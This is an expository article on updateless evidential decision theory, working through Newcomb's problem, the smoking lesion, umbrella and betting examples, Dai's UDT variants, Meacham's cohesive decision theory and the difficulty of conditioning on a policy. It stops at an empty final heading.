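# Updateless evidential decision theory: choosing policies by conditional expected utility

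## Evidential decision theory, updating and policies

Under updateless evidential decision theory, an agent chooses a policy, meaning a rule that pairs every observation she might make with an act, and then does whatever the policy prescribes for the observation she makes. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility given that she adopts it, calculated from the beliefs she held before making any of those observations. The theory combines two older ideas. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by its expected utility given that the agent does it. Its classic statement is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The use of earlier beliefs comes from updateless decision theory, which the entry on the subject at LessWrong, a discussion forum, credits to Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Most disputes about the combined theory begin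 in EDT, where an agent chooses one act at a time.

### The evidential and the causal formula

Decision theorists of both main schools agree that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Under EDT the weights are ordinary conditional probabilities:

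EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here a is an act, o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a. Since division by zero is undefined, the formula gives no value to an act that the agent is certain not to do. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Her utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying, and −2 for failing without studying. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she studies.

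Causal decision theory (CDT) keeps the sum and replaces the probabilities:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention. The agent supposes that she does a, works out what a would cause, and leaves the rest of the world as she believes it to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out several other formulations of CDT. In the philosopher David Lewis's version, the agent averages over hypotheses about what depends causally on her acts, and her choice of act does not change the weight of any hypothesis. For the student the two formulas agree, because studying raises her chance of passing by causing her to pass. They disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. A short entry on the Alignment Forum points out that nobody spoke of "evidential" decision theory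 until there were causal theories to contrast with it. Before then, Jeffrey's kind of sum was simply called expected utility.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case of disagreement is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who has been right about 99% of such choices has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. Nothing the agent does now changes what is in the box.

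| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT the agent's own choice is evidence about the forecast. Given that she takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99; given that she takes both, with probability 0.01. If utility goes by dollars, the two acts come to:

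- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, work through the same case with the same numbers, but mistakenly give the evidential agent's one-box figure as $999,000.

Under CDT, the agent's choice does not affect the contents. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every p, so the agent takes both.

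The disagreement arises even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, EDT favours one box whenever that accuracy exceeds 50.05%, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, builds on this to describe Newcomb problems that someone could stage, with a predictor who relies on ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose.

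One-boxers argue that people who take one box almost always leave with a million dollars and people who take both almost always leave with a thousand, so anyone who wants money should want to be in the first group. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wishes her well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, and it seems perverse to act against advice one already knows. Lewis replied to the one-boxers in *Why Aincha Rich* that the riches "were reserved for the irrational". On his view, the two-boxers never had a million within reach, so they did not throw one away. Yudkowsky and Soares find this unpersuasive because the predictor pays according to the predicted act, whatever the reasoning behind it, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the money.

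Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. He endorses CDT throughout, and in the realistic cases he takes both boxes. But he argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thinking, so the person deliberating could not tell whether she was the participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill it, and CDT itself favours doing so. This argument assumes that an accurate simulation has conscious experiences, which many two-boxers would not grant.

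The dispute over the boxes reflects a general objection to EDT. Lewis (1988) argued in *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, that EDT "commends an irrational policy of managing the news". He meant that the agent chooses what would be pleasant to learn about herself, even in matters she can't control. For example, suppose that smoking is harmless, but that one gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer takes away 10, and cancer has probability 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. By the evidential formula smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −2, so she abstains, although abstaining does nothing about the gene. Under CDT she smokes, because smoking makes her better off by 1 whether or not she has the gene.

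The usual reply is called the tickle defence. If the gene works by producing a craving, the agent can notice the craving (the "tickle") before she decides. The craving is evidence that she has the gene, and once she has taken it into account, smoking is no further evidence of the gene. Her probability of cancer is then the same whether or not she smokes, so the evidential formula favours smoking. Ellery Eells generalised the point, arguing that whatever makes a rational agent choose as she does must work through her beliefs and desires, which she can know by introspection.

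The same reasoning makes the evidential agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the tickle defence answers Lewis by giving up the million. It also assumes a good deal of self-knowledge, and Lewis objected that some agents lack it. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) models deliberation as a process in time and finds that the two theories agree more widely than people had thought, but not everywhere. In his version of Newcomb's problem, Neal stipulates that nothing the participant knows, including how her deliberation is going, changes the probability that the forecast is right given her choice. With a 99% predictor, this condition excludes the tickle defence. If self-knowledge made the contents of the box independent of her choice, the predictor's accuracies for one-boxing and two-boxing would have to add up to 100%, but here they add up to 198%.

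### Priors, observations and policies

So far the agent has had nothing to observe before choosing, but usually she does. For example, a woman decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. From long experience, she expects 40 of every 100 mornings to be dark, with rain following on 30 of them, and 60 to be clear, with rain following on 6. Before she opens the curtains, her probability of rain is 36%. Her prior is the joint probability distribution she holds at that point over sky and rain. Her observation is the sky she then sees. Updating means replacing the prior with the same distribution conditional on the observation. After a dark sky her probability of rain is 30/40, or 75%, and after a clear sky it is 6/60, or 10%.

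Suppose carrying the umbrella has utility −2 for her and getting wet has utility −10. If she updates before choosing, then on a dark morning she compares −2 for taking the umbrella with −7.5 for leaving it, and takes it. On a clear morning she compares −2 with −1 and leaves it at home. An agent who has observed x calculates the expected utility of each act a using P(o | x, a) instead of P(o | a).

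She could also settle the matter the night before by choosing a policy. With two observations and two acts there are four policies, and the prior gives each an average value per morning:

- umbrella always: −2
- umbrella never: −3.6
- umbrella only under a dark sky: −1.4
- umbrella only under a clear sky: −4.2

The third policy is the best, and it prescribes the same acts she would have chosen by looking at the sky and updating. Her decision on dark mornings makes no difference to how often mornings are dark, or to what happens to her on clear ones, so she can choose an act for each kind of morning separately, and choosing the night before works as well as choosing in the morning. Most decisions are like this, so for them it hardly matters whether a theory evaluates acts after updating or policies before updating.

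### When the plan and the later act come apart

LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if, in some cases, she would strictly prefer to commit early to a different choice from the one she would make in the moment. One source of this inconsistency is impatience. Many people find $100 in a week as good as $200 in two weeks, yet would much prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. The same pattern makes getting up early look attractive the evening before and unbearable when the alarm rings. Discounting the future at a constant rate removes this source of inconsistency.

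Another source remains even when the agent's tastes never change. In a story that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will agree to pay $1,000 on arrival. She values her life at $1,000,000. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but detects lies with 99% accuracy, which we can take to mean that he believes 99% of sincere promises and sees through 99% of false ones. While she is in the desert, the expected value of being someone who will pay is 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990. The expected value of being someone who will not pay is 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000, so she would strongly prefer to be someone who will pay.

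Once she is in the city, she has observed that she is alive and updated on it, so her survival has probability 1 whether she pays or not. Paying would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, so she keeps the money under both CDT and EDT. Under EDT, paying was good news only because it was evidence of rescue, and she already knows she was rescued. If she can foresee this in the desert, she cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves her there. This case differs from the umbrella case because what the traveller would do in the city affects whether she reaches it.

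In Newcomb's problem, too, the causal agent's plan conflicts with her later act. Before the predictor makes the forecast, she would bind herself to take only the opaque box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill it. Afterwards, if she is still free to choose, she takes both boxes. EDT avoids this conflict in the standard problem but has trouble when someone offers the agent information. Suppose the predictor will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. She knows that once she sees inside she will take both boxes, whether the opaque box is full or empty. Refusing to pay therefore has an expected value of $11,000. Paying and then taking only the opaque box, unseen, has an expected value of $890,000, so she pays to avoid the information.

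Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is a defect. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is, and that a rational agent should act as she would have bound herself to act, even when nothing binds her. They also report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational plan and a rational later act can differ. Updateless theories recommend following the plan, and updateless evidential decision theory does so by evaluating whole policies by their conditional expected utility under the prior.

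### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

A prior used to rate policies must assign probabilities to the agent's own policy. If the agent is a computer program, its code determines what it returns for a given input, so a program that knows its code but has not finished deciding is unsure of something its knowledge already implies. This is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) compares two computers whose output an onlooker cannot guess. The output of one depends on a coin toss that the onlooker did not see, which no amount of thought would reveal. The other computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which the onlooker could work out by thought alone. Standard probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Any provable statement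 follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so anyone certain of 1 + 1 = 2 must be certain of every theorem, including the ones about distant digits of π.

Their remedy, the logical inductor, is an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day as a slow process proves theorems. They treat each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Roughly, the algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits against its prices while limiting possible losses and using a strategy whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that any algorithm meeting this condition has several useful properties. If late digits of π are hard to predict, its probability for "this digit is a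 7" settles near 10%. Its probabilities respect logical relations between statements in the limit, and it comes to give accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. They also prove that a computable logical inductor exists, but concede that it is impractical. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so an agent that used one to estimate its own choices could have badly wrong probabilities for any particular early decision.

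## Choosing a policy by its conditional expected utility

To apply updateless EDT, an agent needs a list of the observations she might make, a list of the acts open to her after each one, a prior and a utility function. The prior P is a probability distribution over worlds, where a world is a complete account of how things might go, including what she observes and what she does. The utility function U assigns a number to each world. From the two lists she forms every possible policy π, and she rates each policy by

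V(π) = Σ P(w | π) · U(w)

The sum runs over all worlds w, and P(w | π) is the probability of w given that she adopts π. She adopts the policy with the highest V. When she observes o, she does π(o), the act that this policy pairs with o.

The agent uses the observation only in the last step, to look up the act that her chosen policy assigns to it. The observation has no effect on the probabilities P(w | π). In the umbrella example, V is the average value per morning of each of the four policies. The number of policies grows quickly with the number of observations. Two acts and twenty observations give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, policies, so nobody would evaluate them all in practice. The formula also doesn't specify what "adopting π" means when the agent will make only some of the observations, and V is undefined for a policy whose prior probability is zero.

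EDT can already rate plans in this way. Wolfgang Schwarz remarks in a blog post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, that every popular decision theory can evaluate merely hypothetical options, including whole plans. He calls a plan rationally choosable if someone picking among all the plans in advance could rationally choose it, and rationally implementable if the agent could rationally carry out each step. Under EDT a plan can be choosable but not implementable, like the desert traveller's plan to pay the driver. Under updateless EDT the best plan is always implementable, because an act counts as rational when the best plan prescribes it.

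### When updating gives the same answer

Suppose that every world contains exactly one of the observations. The agent can then group the worlds by observation and rewrite the sum as

V(π) = Σₒ P(o | π) · EU(o, π)

where EU(o, π) is the expected utility given that she observes o and adopts π. This is bookkeeping and holds for any prior. The sum splits into separate decisions if two conditions hold:

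- (a) The probability of each observation is the same under every policy, so P(o | π) = P(o).
- (b) After an observation, the outcome depends on the policy only through the act it prescribes there, so EU(o, π) = EU(o, a), where a = π(o).

With both conditions in place,

V(π) = Σₒ P(o) · EU(o, π(o))

Each term now depends on a single entry of the policy, so the agent can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. Because the weight P(o) is a fixed positive number, it does not affect which act is best after o. The best policy therefore prescribes, after each o, the act with the highest EU(o, a), which is also the act an evidential agent who updated on o would choose. In the umbrella case, dark mornings contribute 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8 if she takes the umbrella and 0.4 × (−7.5) = −3 if she leaves it. Clear mornings contribute −1.2 if she takes it and −0.6 if she leaves it. The best policy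 is to take the umbrella on dark mornings and leave it on clear ones, which gives −0.8 − 0.6 = −1.4.

The argument extends to an agent who makes several observations in a row, provided that her utility is a sum of separate scores and her decisions do not affect what she observes later. In an example from Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), an urn holds five red and five white balls, and someone draws them one by one without replacement. Before each draw, an algorithm states a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The best prediction is the share of red balls among those left: 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two. Updating gives these numbers, but Dai's algorithm can also reach them without updating, by looking for the function from past draws to predictions that has the best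 average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. Dai explains that updating is unnecessary because a possible world where the agent's choice on the present input makes no difference adds the same amount to the expected utility of every option, so she can ignore that world without setting its probability to zero.

The desert traveller's case breaks condition (a), since she has a 99% chance of being in the city if her policy is to pay and a 1% chance if her policy is to refuse. A betting case from Frank Arntzenius, which Meacham (2010) retells in *Binding and Its Consequences*, breaks it more surprisingly. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it.

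An evidential bettor who updates on the forecast always backs the Red Sox. If she is going to win, $2 is better than $1, and if she is going to lose, losing $1 is better than losing $2. Over ten games she can expect to win once and lose nine times, which leaves her $7 down. Suppose she compares policies instead. A bettor who switched teams according to the forecast would make a true forecast impossible for one result of the game, and the rules exclude her. That leaves two policies:

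- always the Yankees: 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70 a game
- always the Red Sox: 0.9 × (−$1) + 0.1 × $2 = −$0.70 a game

Updateless EDT therefore recommends the Yankees, for an expected gain of $7. The forecast "you will win" has probability 0.9 if the bettor's policy is to back the Yankees and 0.1 if it is to back the Red Sox. The updating bettor takes the forecast as fixed and chooses the best bet given it, but her policy affects which forecast she is likely to hear.

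The three standard test problems also violate the conditions. In counterfactual mugging, a coin toss determines whether the agent is asked for money or is rewarded if it would have paid when asked, which violates (b). Transparent Newcomb, in which the agent can see inside both boxes, violates (a). XOR blackmail, in which a letter's arrival depends on whether the agent would pay, violates both.

### One entry at a time, or the whole policy

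An agent can refuse to update and still decide one act at a time. Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, which he later named UDT1, works in this way. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives exact definitions of this version and its successor. Both describe each way the universe might be as a computer program, and some of these programs run the agent's own algorithm. The algorithm receives an input X, which contains all her memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. A function M, which Dai calls a mathematical intuition, supplies the probability M(X, Y, E) that the programs would run in the manner E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The algorithm returns the Y that maximises

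EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over all the ways E in which the programs might run. Nothing in this sum restricts it to programs in which the algorithm actually receives X, so the agent has not updated on X. But she has asked only about her output on that one input.

Dai published the revised version, UDT1.1, in February 2010. In UDT1.1, M takes a complete input-output mapping f instead of the pair X and Y, and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs run in the manner E if the algorithm implements f. The algorithm finds the best mapping f* without using any input, then returns f*(X). McAllister points out that it needs to find f* only once. If we read M as an ordinary conditional probability, UDT1.1 becomes the rule for V(π), and UDT1 becomes a rule that conditions on a single pair, "on observation o, I do a". Dai does not specify how M works, so this reading is an addition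 to his theory.

The case that led him to the revision is a coordination game. Someone copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy, unable to talk to the other, chooses A or B. Say that each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. A policy here assigns a letter to each number:

| Letter on "1" | Letter on "2" | Each copy gets |
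|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

An agent who rates whole policies sees that two of them are worth $10. She needs some way to break the tie, and any fixed rule will do, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. Both copies run the same calculation, so both arrive at "A on 1, B on 2", and they choose differently. (If each broke the tie with a private coin toss, they would still match half the time.)

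An agent who rates one input-output pair at a time has a harder problem. The copy with the number 1 asks how good it would be to return A on input "1", and the answer depends on what she would then return on "2". Suppose she thinks it 90% likely that the copies choose alike, and her prior treats A and B symmetrically. Then A and B are each worth $1 to her. Her fixed rule for ties picks A, the other copy reasons the same way and also picks A, and they get nothing. They can also fail without a tie. Suppose the prior gives 40% to both copies choosing A and 20% to each of the other three policies. Given A on "1", the chance of B on "2" is 0.2/0.6, or a third, and given B on "1", the chance of A on "2" is 0.2/0.4, or a half. So the copy with the number 1 picks B, the copy with the number 2 picks B by the same arithmetic, and they again get nothing.

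A one-pair agent can succeed with a suitable prior. If the prior gives 70% to "A on 1, B on 2" and 10% to each of the other policies, the copy with the number 1 picks A and the copy with the number 2 picks B. But whoever wrote that prior had already chosen the coordinated policy. An agent that rates whole policies doesn't need such a prior, because each policy in the table determines what both copies get, whatever nonzero prior probability the policy has.

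For an evidential agent, rating one pair at a time has a further problem, which can arise even when conditions (a) and (b) both hold. In the umbrella example, suppose the woman is unsure of her own habits. She gives probability 1/2 to always taking the umbrella, 1/4 to never taking it and 1/4 to taking it only under a dark sky. If she takes it on a clear morning, she must be someone who always takes it, which is worth −2. If she leaves it on a clear morning, she is equally likely to be someone who never takes it (−3.6) or someone who takes it only under a dark sky (−1.4), for an average of −2.5. Under the one-pair rule she therefore carries an umbrella when the sky is clear, because doing so is evidence that she carries one when it is dark. She also takes it on dark mornings under this rule, so she ends up with a policy worth −2 when one worth −1.4 was available. This would not happen if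 she were already sure what she does on dark mornings. Conditioning on the whole policy avoids the problem in every case like this one, because the policy already specifies what she does on dark mornings.

### Binding and cohesive decision theory

Meacham proposed much the same rule in a 2010 philosophy journal paper that does not cite Dai. He was replying to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had described agents who end up badly off by making a series of individually sensible choices. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, of size 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and offers them to Eve one after another within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she loses 10 and must leave Eden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece adds a little to her total, so she accepts them all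 and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne attribute Eve's bad result to her inability to bind herself. If she could commit in advance to a finite number of pieces, standard decision theory would let her do it, so they think the theory is not at fault. Meacham answers that a problem in which the agent can bind herself is a different problem, so her doing well there does not defend what the theory recommends here. He accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result does not count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But a theory that tells the agent to do what she would have bound herself to do avoids Eve's bad result without binding, and he constructs one, which he calls cohesive decision theory.

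Its policies are comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, and a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences (her degrees of belief), her utilities and the acts available to her. Meacham rates a strategy CS by its cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

The agent's initial credences are ic and her initial utilities are iu. In the evidential form, ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in w conditional on her following CS. In the causal form, it is her initial credence in w after imaging on CS, which moves the probability of each world where she does not follow CS to the most similar world where she does. The two forms disagree if a Newcomb predictor made the forecast before the agent was born. Her strategy could not have caused the forecast, so under the causal form she should take both boxes. Her strategy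 is still evidence about the forecast, so under the evidential form she should take one.

The evidential form is updateless EDT with a richer set of inputs to the policy. It needs a small change to handle Eve's case, where accepting the first 101 pieces is better than accepting the first 100, and so on without end. Since no strategy is best, Meacham permits any that comes close enough to the upper limit.

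People had asked him why anyone should act on her initial credences when she now knows more. He replies that the strategy takes account of what she has learned, since her current credences are among its inputs. He says that anyone who claims the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility by current credences is assuming the theory in dispute. He is less sure which credences should count as initial. He finds it arbitrary to use those the agent happened to start life with, and prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. For an agent who does not know what her initial credences were, he offers a variant that averages over what they might have been.

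He also admits that his theories have odd consequences. In one example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. Updateless EDT does too if that strategy is on her list, because V(π) measures how good it would be to carry out all of π and does not account for the chance that she would carry out only part of it. She could remove every policy she would fail to carry out, but then she has to predict her own conduct before she can apply the theory.

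The idea that a rational plan can justify an otherwise irrational act predates both Meacham's paper and Dai's posts. David Gauthier developed it in a series of papers from *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) to *Assure and Threaten* (1994). MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, describes the situations Gauthier relied on, in which an agent maximises her utility by intending to do something but would not maximise it by doing it. Gauthier held that the intention is rational because forming it maximises utility, and that if the intention is rational, so is carrying it out.

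Nuclear deterrence is the obvious example. Say an attack lowers a country's utility by 100, and retaliating lowers it by another 50 without undoing any of the damage. The chance of an attack is 5% if the country would retaliate and 50% if it would not. Before any attack, the policy of retaliating has an expected utility of 0.05 × (−150) = −7.5, and the policy of not retaliating has one of 0.5 × (−100) = −50. After an attack, retaliating gives −150 and holding back gives −100. Gauthier's principle and updateless EDT both favour retaliation, even after the threat has failed to prevent an attack. Many people will take this as a reason to reject both.

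Meacham observes that his theories, unlike Gauthier's and the related proposals of Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen, do not require the agent to have made a plan, committed herself or had any special willpower. Gauthier's argument would not apply to a government that had never thought about retaliation until the missiles landed, because the government would have no earlier intention to retaliate. Under updateless EDT, the government would still ask which policy was best given its prior, and retaliate.

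### Choosing policies and still updating

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, also put whole policies behind the conditioning bar. They study an agent who acts and observes in turn over a fixed lifetime, as part of an environment that may contain hidden information about her. They extend EDT to this setting in two ways. In the action-evidential theory she predicts her next observation from the history so far and her next act. In the policy-evidential theory she also uses the rest of her policy as evidence, up to the end of her life. If h is the history, a the next act, e the next observation and u(e) its utility, the policy-evidential value of π is

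V(π | h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a, π) · [u(e) + V(π | h, a, e)]

where π to the right of the bar stands for the acts it prescribes from then on.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference between action-evidential and policy-evidential agents with a parasite that makes its hosts want to pet kittens. An agent has a 50% chance of carrying it. Being sick lowers her utility by 10, and seeing a doctor, who will test her and remove the parasite, lowers it by 4. Later she may meet a kitten, and petting it adds 1. Neither kind of agent would pet the kitten, since petting is evidence of the parasite. Her expected loss from skipping the doctor is therefore 10 times the probability that she is infected, so she should go if that probability is above 40%. The action-evidential agent puts it at 50% and goes. The policy-evidential agent takes into account from the start that she would not pet a kitten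 if she met one, which lowers the probability enough that she stays home. Everitt and colleagues count that as a mistake, since not petting kittens doesn't cure her. She has no history yet when she decides about the doctor, so an updateless evidential agent with the same prior would make the same mistake.

The two theories come apart once she has observed something. The history h stands behind the bar in the formula, so the policy-evidential agent conditions on everything she has seen, and she chooses policies without being updateless. In Newcomb's problem she refuses to look into the opaque box before choosing, for the same reason that an ordinary evidential agent would pay not to see inside. The updateless agent has no reason to refuse. What she does after looking is part of a policy that she rates from the prior, and that policy can be to take one box whatever she sees. So choosing whole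 policies and refusing to update are separate steps, and a theory can take either without the other:

| | Rates one act at a time | Rates whole policies |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on observations | EDT; the action-evidential theory | the policy-evidential theory of Everitt and colleagues |
| Judges from the prior | UDT1, read evidentially | updateless EDT; the evidential form of Meacham's theory |

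For a causal agent who updates, it makes no difference whether she evaluates single acts or whole policies. Everitt and colleagues prove that her prediction of the next observation is the same whether she supposes an intervention on her next act or on her whole future policy, because an intervention on later acts gives no evidence about anything earlier.

Updating also protects the policy-evidential agent from a kind of cheating, in which she lowers the probability of rain by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rains. Histories in which it rains and she does that are very improbable, so rain is improbable conditional on the plan. Everitt and colleagues reply that most such plans fail their test of time consistency, which requires each act to be the best one when the time comes, because the strange act would usually not be best if it did rain. Under updateless EDT she never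 reevaluates the act after the rain starts, so this test cannot rule the plan out. Only the meaning of "given that she adopts π" could.

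## What it means to condition on a policy

To calculate V(π), the agent needs P(w | π), the probability of each world given that she adopts π. Ordinary EDT conditions on acts, which either happen in a world or don't. A policy also specifies what the agent would do after observations she never makes. A probability distribution over observations, acts and outcomes doesn't include that information, so it doesn't by itself determine P(w | π).

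### One table, two stories

Abram Demski illustrates the difficulty in *The Happy Dance Problem*, a post whose ideas he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*. An agent may or may not receive a pile of money. If she receives it, she can do a happy dance, but she would rather not, because dancing embarrasses her. Her prior and her utilities are:

| What happens | Probability | Utility |
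|---|---|---|
| No money | 0.5 | $0 |
| Money, and she doesn't dance | 0.1 | $1,000 |
| Money, and she dances | 0.4 | $900 |

She thinks that if the money comes, she will dance with probability 80%. Her two policies are to dance if she gets the money and not to dance if she gets it.

At least two stories fit these numbers. In the first, 80% of people like her are dancers, and a lottery gives the money to half of the dancers and half of the others. The policy of dancing is then worth 0.5 × $900 = $450, and the policy of not dancing is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500. In the second, only half of the people are dancers. A donor guesses what each person would do with the money, is right 80% of the time, and gives it only to those he guesses are dancers. Dancing is then worth 0.8 × $900 = $720, and not dancing is worth 0.2 × $1,000 = $200. The stories differ only in how many of the people who got nothing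 would have danced, which is 80% under the lottery and 20% under the donor. The table has one row for all of these people, so an agent who knows only the table can't tell which policy is better.

The easy fix is to add a variable for the policy and write down the probability of everything else given each of its values. In the lottery story one would write 50% for both policies, and in the donor story 80% and 20%, leaving only multiplication to do. Demski calls this "just cheating", because anyone who can fill in those probabilities already knows how to condition on a policy. He thinks this trick is why he and his colleagues took so long to notice that updateless decision theory is hard to define, even for an agent with no uncertainty about mathematics.

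MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add such a variable systematically. Their diagrams contain a node for each event and another for the mechanism behind it. The mechanism behind the agent's act is her decision rule, which sets how she responds to what she sees. For transparent Newcomb, they draw an arrow from the decision rule to the mechanism that produces the prediction, because they know from the problem description what the predictor is predicting. With this arrow in place, an agent who evaluates decision rules without conditioning on what she sees takes one box.

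Recent work on learning agents also takes the dependence as given. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that keep a list of candidate policies and rate each by its worst expected reward over a set of possible environments. In Newcomb-like problems the set may differ from one policy to the next, and the function from policies to sets is an input to the calculation. This is fine if the aim is to describe a problem or find its best policy. But an evidential agent is supposed to need only her own probabilities, and the question is whether she can derive P(w | π) from them.

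### The material conditional

One candidate for the event "she follows the policy of dancing" is the material conditional "no money, or she dances", which is true in every row of the table except the one where she gets the money and doesn't dance. Its probability is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Given this event, the probability of getting the money and dancing is 0.4/0.9, or 44.4%, so dancing is worth $400. The material conditional for the other policy has probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and given that event, the probability of getting the money is 0.1/0.6, or 16.7%, so not dancing is worth $166.67. The agent therefore dances in order to make the money more likely. She would do so even if dancing cost $600 instead of $100.

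Both events include all the worlds without money, so their probabilities add up to 1.5, although she can have only one of the two policies. The $400 figure is right if everyone who got no money would have danced, and the $166.67 figure is right if none of them would have, but no assumption about what they would have done makes both figures right.

The policy-evidential theory of Everitt and colleagues conditions in this way. They define following π as the set of all histories in which the agent's acts agree with π, so a history without rain agrees with any plan about what to do in the rain. Their agent still doesn't dance, because it tests plans for time consistency, and $1,000 is better than $900 once the money has arrived. An updateless agent doesn't apply that test.

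Reading a policy as a material conditional can reverse a sensible decision when a possible observation is unwelcome. Suppose the woman with the umbrella is 99% sure that she takes it under a dark sky and 99% sure that she leaves it at home under a clear one. Conditional on the policy of doing both, her average is −1.4, as before. Conditional on the policy of always leaving it at home, her average is higher, at −1.04. She almost never leaves it on a dark morning, so nearly all the worlds that fit this policy have clear skies, and the probability of a dark sky falls from 40% to 0.7%. She therefore decides to go without an umbrella even under dark skies, although her decision does not make dark skies any less frequent.

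Philosophers know this effect from asking how someone should change her beliefs on learning a statement of the form "if A, then B". Conditioning on the material conditional always lowers the probability of A, unless A or B was already certain or excluded. Someone who learns that A guarantees B has ruled out the case where A is true and B is false, so she should find A less likely. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) defend the result in *Learning From Conditionals*.

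Their hardest case comes from Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn. Sarah and her sister Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel at sunset, and Sarah assumes that they can sit inside if it rains. Marian finds out that a wedding party will have the inside room if it rains, and tells Sarah that in that case they can't have their drinks. Suppose Sarah initially thought that rain was 30% likely and a wedding party 10% likely, independently of rain. Conditioning on the material conditional lowers her probability of rain to about 4%, which is absurd. Eva and colleagues answer that she has also learned that something unrelated to the weather will keep them from sitting inside. If she conditions on that as well, her probability of rain stays at 30%.

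The answer works for Sarah because she knows enough about hotels to treat weddings and weather as independent. An agent choosing a policy could similarly reason that whatever makes her a dancer has nothing to do with the money, which would be true in the lottery case but not in the donor case.

### Staying as close as possible to the prior

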